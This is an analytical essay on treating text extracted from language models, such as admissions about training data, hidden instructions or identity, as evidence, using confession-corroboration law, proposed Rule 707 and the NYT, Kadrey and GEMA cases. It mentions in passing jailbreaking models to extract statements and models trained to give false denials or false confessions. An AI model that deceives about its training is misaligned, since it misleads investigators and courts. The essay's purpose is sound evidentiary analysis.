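| "I was trained to behave like this" | Behaviour tests before and after each training stage | Saved versions of the model | Whether the developer intended it |
| "I did this, and here is why" | Logs of the action and the decision behind it | The operator's or platform's records | Reasons that nobody recorded |

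## How much corroboration investigators should require

A journalist who has an extracted statement and a suggestive server log must decide whether the two together justify accusing a company. Criminal courts face a similar decision when the main evidence is a confession. American and Scottish courts generally refuse to convict on a confession alone, but they have disagreed about what other evidence to require.

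### What has to accompany a confession

The traditional American requirement is the corpus delicti (Latin for "body of the crime") rule. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. United States* (1954), the rule at first covered only serious violent crimes. Prosecutors needed independent proof that someone had inflicted the violence, but the confession could then be the only evidence of who had done it.

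Requiring independent evidence that a crime happened protects people who confess to imaginary crimes. This rule would have blocked a prosecution based on ChatGPT's confession, since nobody had shown that the hack took place. It does little for people who confess falsely to real crimes. George Whitmore confessed to murders that had happened, so evidence of the killings would have satisfied the rule. An investigator would make a similar mistake by confirming that somebody had scraped a publisher's archive and then relying on a jailbroken model's statement to identify the developer.

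The rule also works badly for crimes that leave no visible injury. A jury convicted Smith of evading income tax over four years, and prosecutors could not show that anyone had evaded tax without showing who had. The Court chose to keep the requirement for such crimes, and held that the independent evidence must implicate the accused. Training a model on a text is more like tax evasion than murder in this respect, because it leaves the text intact and the only evidence to find is about a particular developer.

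In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court chose between two versions of the corroboration rule that lower courts had been using. It held that the corroboration need not prove the crime by itself. Prosecutors must offer "substantial independent evidence which would tend to establish the trustworthiness of the statement", and the statement and the other evidence together must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

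Opper supplied goggles for Air Force survival kits. After an engineer rejected them, an Air Force employee called Hollifield argued for accepting them. Opper told the FBI that he had handed Hollifield $1,000 in Chicago on 14 April 1951, but said it was a loan. Records showed a call from Hollifield's home to Opper on 13 April, an airline ticket to Chicago in Hollifield's name for the next day, and a $1,000 cheque that Opper cashed on the 16th. These records made his admission of the payment believable, though they did not prove bribery.

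The records were no evidence that Hollifield had done anything for Opper, so the government had to prove that part of the offence entirely with other evidence. Corroborating one part of a statement therefore doesn't corroborate the rest. In *Smith*, the Court required support for every element of an offence that rested on an admission. Scottish law is looser. The High Court of Justiciary's *Reference by HMA against CLB* quotes a judge who explained in 1893 that one witness can prove any single fact, though not the whole case. The American rule suits language models better, because they often mix accurate and invented details in one answer.

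*Smith* also shows that evidence is not independent if it comes from the person who made the statement. A government agent testified that Smith had held only modest jobs before the years in question, which suggested that he had no hidden savings. But the agent had learned this from Smith, so the U.S. Supreme Court treated it as Smith's own statement and required corroboration, which his tax returns provided. By the same reasoning, a news article that quotes a chatbot does not corroborate the chatbot's statement.

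The Court required corroboration for statements that excuse the speaker as well as those that incriminate, because being under suspicion can distort both. A regulator should be as cautious about a model's denial that it learned from private data as about an admission that it did.

### Details that only the culprit should know

In Scotland, discoveries that police make through a confession can help to corroborate it. Peter Manuel confessed to a series of murders, then led police to the field where he had buried Isabelle Cooke and to the place where he had hidden one of her shoes. His lawyer argued on appeal that these discoveries were too closely tied to the confession to count as independent support, but the High Court of Justiciary held in *Manuel v. H. M. Advocate* (1958) that they could be sufficient corroboration. At the same trial, according to The Spectator's *Dark Virtue*, the judge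 found too little corroboration for Manuel's confession to another murder, and that charge failed.

The court was right about the discoveries, because the body was already in the field when Manuel's confession led the police there. A fact can corroborate a statement if it existed independently of that statement, even if the investigator would not have found it otherwise. If a model's answer prompts a publisher to check a server log from last year, that log is still independent evidence.

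Contamination can make a false confession appear to contain what Scottish lawyers call special knowledge, as it did in nearly all the false confessions that Garrett studied. This problem did not arise in Manuel's case because he showed the police something they had not found. When the questioner already knows the detail, a match is weak evidence unless a complete record shows who mentioned it first.

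Special knowledge is also stronger evidence when there were more plausible wrong answers. A model guessing the month in which a developer collected some data has roughly a 1 in 12 chance of being right, but it has almost no chance of guessing a random eight-character file name. Even if the investigator later confirms the file name, that shows only that the information reached the model. It may have come from a leaked document or a web search instead of the developer's own records.

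Some reformers have considered replacing the corroboration requirement with a larger jury majority. Davidson and Ferguson (2014), in *The Corroboration Requirement in Scottish Criminal Trials*, call this a poor substitute in confession cases. An investigator who asks five AI models whether a transcript is convincing has the same problem, because none of the models has any information beyond the transcript. All five may find it convincing, as mock jurors often did with detailed false confessions.

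### Machine output in court

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can question the speaker under oath in front of the jury.

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Roth explains why these rules fit machines badly. She opens with the case of a man whom border officers arrested near the US-Mexico border. He said he had been on the Mexican side, but an officer had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled marker north of the border. The appeal court acknowledged that the marker would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand, but allowed it as evidence because a program had placed it.

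Roth thinks the court overlooked that a machine can be wrong in ways that resemble human unreliability. Its programming may produce falsehoods by design, its output may be ambiguous, or it may analyse the data incorrectly. An oath addresses none of these problems. Questioning the programmer may not help either, since the output depends on many people and on the machine's own processing. A language model is an extreme case because developers can train it to give a false denial, and an engineer who worked on the training usually could not explain why it produced a particular sentence.

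Roth also separates machine output whose value as evidence depends on the machine's credibility from output whose value does not, such as output offered for some purpose other than its truth. This resembles the distinction between testimony and a specimen.

Roth lists possible safeguards instead of a general ban. They include access to the machine before trial, disclosure of its earlier outputs, and corroboration requirements like those for confessions. In one murder case, two programs for analysing DNA mixtures gave conflicting results about whether the defendant was a likely contributor. A rule requiring the same result from a second program would have ended the prosecution before trial.

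A second opinion is less useful with language models, because they learn from much of the same text and can share its errors. Roth also suggests that courts might one day let lawyers question advanced systems in front of a jury to resolve ambiguities or press them on inconsistencies. That would be risky with a chatbot, which might adopt whatever answer the lawyer suggested.

In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University points out that no American rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Roth rejects this approach, arguing that the hearsay rule relies on oaths and cross-examination, and already excludes too much useful evidence.

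Bellin's proposal would distinguish between extracted statements in roughly the right way. Hearsay covers only statements offered for their truth, so the rule would apply to a chatbot's account of its training but not to a memorised passage. The usual hearsay exceptions would need care, though. Courts often admit an opposing party's own statements, and a publisher might argue that ChatGPT's words are OpenAI's. A court that accepted this argument would be treating an unreliable answer as a corporate admission.

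### Proposed Rule 707

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, American federal courts test the reliability of AI output when an expert witness relies on it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, identified a gap when a party offers the output without an expert. A technician could print an answer without knowing how the system produced it.

The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would have applied the main requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Others thought it was too early for a rule, while groups including the American Civil Liberties Union replied that unsupported AI evidence was already reaching courts. Some feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without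 experts. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal. It prepared a revised draft that covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The draft could take effect only after another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date it could take effect more than three years away.

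The committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the advocacy group LCJ, describes an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's undated article *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Rule 707 is therefore still a draft in late 2026 and may never become law.

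It is also unclear whether the rule would cover a model's admission about its training. The admission sounds like a witness recalling a fact, which is not expert testimony, but a court might decide that only an expert could say what a model was trained on.

The committee's notes are useful whatever happens to the rule. In them, the committee tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing side has had access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude it unless validation studies show a low error rate. A jailbroken model's account of its training would probably fail this test, because nobody appears to have published an error rate for such accounts.

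### How courts have treated elicited text

The best-known dispute about text elicited from a model began in December 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and included in its complaint long passages from its articles that GPT-4 had reproduced. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI said that getting these results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, with prompts that broke its terms of use and contained portions of the articles. The newspaper's lawyers replied that they had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

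Some of these complaints matter more than others. Tens of thousands of attempts would barely weaken the evidence that GPT-4 had memorised a long article, because a chance match would still be extremely unlikely, but they would greatly weaken a claim that ordinary readers could use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper. Supplying part of an article in the prompt weakens the evidence only if the newspaper counts that part as the model's output. A breach of the terms of use does not affect whether the text matches.

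In April 2025 the judge, Sidney Stein, let the main copyright claims proceed. At that stage a court asks whether the allegations are plausible, so the decision did not establish how the newspaper had obtained the passages or how typical they were.

Two months later, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, considered a failure to extract text in a lawsuit that Richard Kadrey and other authors had brought against Meta. Even with adversarial prompts, Meta's expert could get no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book from the company's Llama models. Chhabria treated this as evidence that Llama's output was not replacing the books. It was not evidence that Meta had left the books out of training, and Meta did not dispute that it had trained on them.

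In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics and ruled out coincidence because of the lyrics' length and complexity. It concluded that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was a form of copying. It also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs. The decision was open to appeal.

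The court's reasoning about coincidence agrees with the research on memorisation. Because the lyrics were widely copied, the outputs alone could not have shown where OpenAI got them. This mattered little in Munich because OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics had been in its training data. In each of these cases, the judges considered whether a model had reproduced particular text, and nobody had to rely on a chatbot's description of its own training.

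### How strong the evidence has to be

No court has set a standard for extracted statements about training. The scale below combines the legal rules with the experiments on models. A statement is a lead if it justifies looking further, and supporting evidence if it deserves some weight alongside other evidence. A finding is a conclusion that an investigator could publish as fact.

The evidence needed for a finding depends on how likely the claim was beforehand and how sure the investigator must be. In a civil case, the claim usually has to be more likely true than not. A public accusation of theft should probably meet a higher standard, such as a 95% probability. The next table assumes, generously, that the model always makes the statement when the claim is true. The last column shows how many independent tests with false claims the model would have to complete without answering "yes" before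 an investigator could be 95% confident that the likelihood ratio was high enough.

| Starting probability | Probability wanted | Likelihood ratio needed | Tests with no false "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 50% | Over 4 | 11 |
| 20% | 95% | 76 | 227 |
| 5% | Over 50% | Over 19 | 56 |
| 5% | 95% | 361 | 1,080 |

An investigator could run 11 such tests in an afternoon, but running 1,080 would require 1,080 archives that are comparable with the disputed one and provably absent from the training data. Finding an independent source is usually an easier way to reach a probability of 95%. For example, if a statement has a likelihood ratio of 4 and an independent server log has a ratio of 20, together they raise a 20% probability to 95%, while the log alone would raise it to 83%.

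Corroboration does not give value to a statement that had none. If the statement had a ratio of 1.28, the highest that the publisher's leading message could produce in the earlier example, it would raise the 83% only to 86%. An investigator in that position should report a finding about the log and leave out the dramatic quotation.

### What an investigator should record and test

To treat a statement as a lead, investigators need at least the full transcript, including any system prompt, prefill and earlier turns, and the model's version and settings. Without these, nobody can tell whether the prompt suggested the answer. Where possible, the transcript should come from the service itself or from a recording, because anyone can edit a screenshot.

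For supporting evidence, the investigator must also report every attempt, including failures. Suppose a model falsely claims to have learned from an archive in 1% of conversations. Asking 100 times gives a 63% chance of getting the false claim at least once, and asking 300 times gives a 95% chance. A reader who sees only the successful transcript can't tell whether the model makes the claim in 1% of conversations or in all of them. Failures matter less when the model reproduces a long passage word for word, but they still show how easily an ordinary user could obtain it.

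The investigator then needs the answers to a neutral question and to a matching question that contains a false alternative. Without these controls, the likelihood ratio is unknown.

Investigators can also test whether an answer reflects general knowledge by putting the same questions to an older model whose training data ended before the disputed text existed. If that model also produces a statement that it learned from the text, the statement probably comes from the wording of the question or from what people generally say about AI companies. Agreement between newer models is harder to interpret, because their developers may all have used the text.

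Any supposedly secret detail must be absent from the prompt and the public web. Before questioning begins, the investigator should write down what is already known and leave the list with someone else. Ideally, the questioner has never seen the disputed details, like the experimenter who did not know which of Russano's students had cheated. The investigator should turn off web search and check public sources, including pages that are no longer online, because the model may have learned from them.

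A finding normally requires at least one source that does not depend on the model. Repeated answers from the model do not qualify, nor do answers from a second model trained on its outputs, or statements from a company spokesperson who knows only what the published transcript says. Server logs, training records, a planted string, or a document that predates the conversation can qualify.

In a footnote to *Smith*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed that some admissions might not need corroboration if the circumstances gave strong reason to think them reliable. A model's output comes close to this exception when it reproduces a long, distinctive passage that was not in the prompt, because the original text is a source that does not depend on the model.

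| Claim | Lead | Supporting evidence | Enough for a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text was in the training data | The model says so in reply to a neutral question, or reproduces a short phrase | It says so far more often than for comparable texts left out of training | A long, distinctive match that control texts do not produce, or a match in the training data |
| These are its hidden instructions | One extraction | The same specific text in separate conversations, but not when the prompt is empty | A match with the operator's copy, or with a random string the operator planted |
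| It came from another company or model | A wrong name in reply to a plain question | The wrong name is much more common than in comparison models, and first appears after tuning | A provenance test with a known error rate in similar conditions, plus access logs or company records |
| Its developer trained it to behave in a certain way | A specific description that the question did not suggest | Tests confirm the behaviour, and the model does not describe AI systems in general the same way | Saved versions show when the behaviour appeared, and records show what the developer rewarded |
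| It did something, for a stated reason | A time, recipient or file that someone can check | The model had the relevant log in its input and copied it accurately | The original logs, plus a record of the decision if the claim includes a reason |

The requirements in each row reflect how much access a model is likely to have to the subject. They are lightest for memorised text because the output contains the evidence. For claims about a developer's intentions, the model's statement adds almost nothing at the last stage, and an investigator who has the records could leave it out.

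### Applying the scale to Claude, ChatGPT and Kimi

Weiss's first copy of the Claude document was a lead. It became supporting evidence when he regenerated the text ten times with nearly identical results. Askell's confirmation then justified a finding that Anthropic had trained Claude on a document much like the one Weiss published. As in *Opper*, the corroboration covered only some of the claims in the output. It did not confirm every sentence, or the model's false label for the text.

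ChatGPT's confession isn't even a lead, because Heaton supplied its content and it contained nothing anyone could look up. OpenAI's logs might show whether one of its systems had sent the texts, but the accusation alone would have been just as good a reason to check them.

Kimi introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi", which is a reasonable lead because the greeting did not suggest the name. Anthropic's account records are stronger evidence but, like the phone call, ticket and cheque in *Opper*, they support only part of the claim. They could establish that Moonshot received Claude's answers, but not that it trained Kimi on them. An investigator could fairly publish the allegation and the evidence for it, but should wait for Moonshot's records, a provenance test or the results of the Chinese investigation before making a finding about training.

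### Secretive developers and compelled disclosure

These requirements may seem to favour developers that disclose the least. Extracted statements are easy to check when a company publishes its training data, but a company that keeps everything secret can dismiss each one as a hallucination and withhold the records that would settle the matter. *Smith* warns courts against extending restrictions on confessions beyond the danger that justifies them.

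The objection is a good reason to require little corroboration before opening an investigation, but requiring less for a finding would not solve the problem. Models also produce false confessions about honest developers, and a rule that accepted them would penalize the developers whose models are most agreeable. It would be better to let a lead justify compelling the developer to disclose evidence. The claimant would still have to prove the claim, but only after seeing that evidence.

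The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a similar rule for deepfakes, proposed Rule 901(c). To force an inquiry into whether a recording is fake, a party would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. The same two steps would suit disputes about training, except that the claimant's initial evidence should oblige the developer to produce records, not to prove its innocence.

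In the New York Times case, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant and that disclosure threatened users' privacy. The newspapers argued that they needed the logs partly to answer the accusation that they had manufactured their evidence by hacking. Logs of ordinary use can test that accusation far better than more jailbreaks could, because the newspapers did not write the prompts.

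Disclosure has drawbacks. Those 20 million conversations belonged to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and a rival could use a weak claim to get at a company's trade secrets. Courts can limit both problems by asking for samples, appointing a neutral expert to search the data, or restricting who sees the results. The amount of disclosure should also depend on the quality of the lead. A wrong name in reply to a plain question might justify searching the tuning data for that name, but a "yes" to a leading question should not justify any disclosure.

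US courts can let a jury assume that records a developer destroyed were unfavourable to it, but only if the developer meant to keep them from the other side. An ordinary refusal to comment is much weaker evidence.

Journalists and independent researchers usually cannot compel disclosure, but they can publish an extracted statement as an unconfirmed lead, with the full transcript and the failed attempts, and ask the developer a specific question. "Did your tuning data contain any of Claude's answers?" is harder to evade than "Why does your chatbot say it is Claude?" A false answer from a company can also have legal consequences that a chatbot's answer does not.
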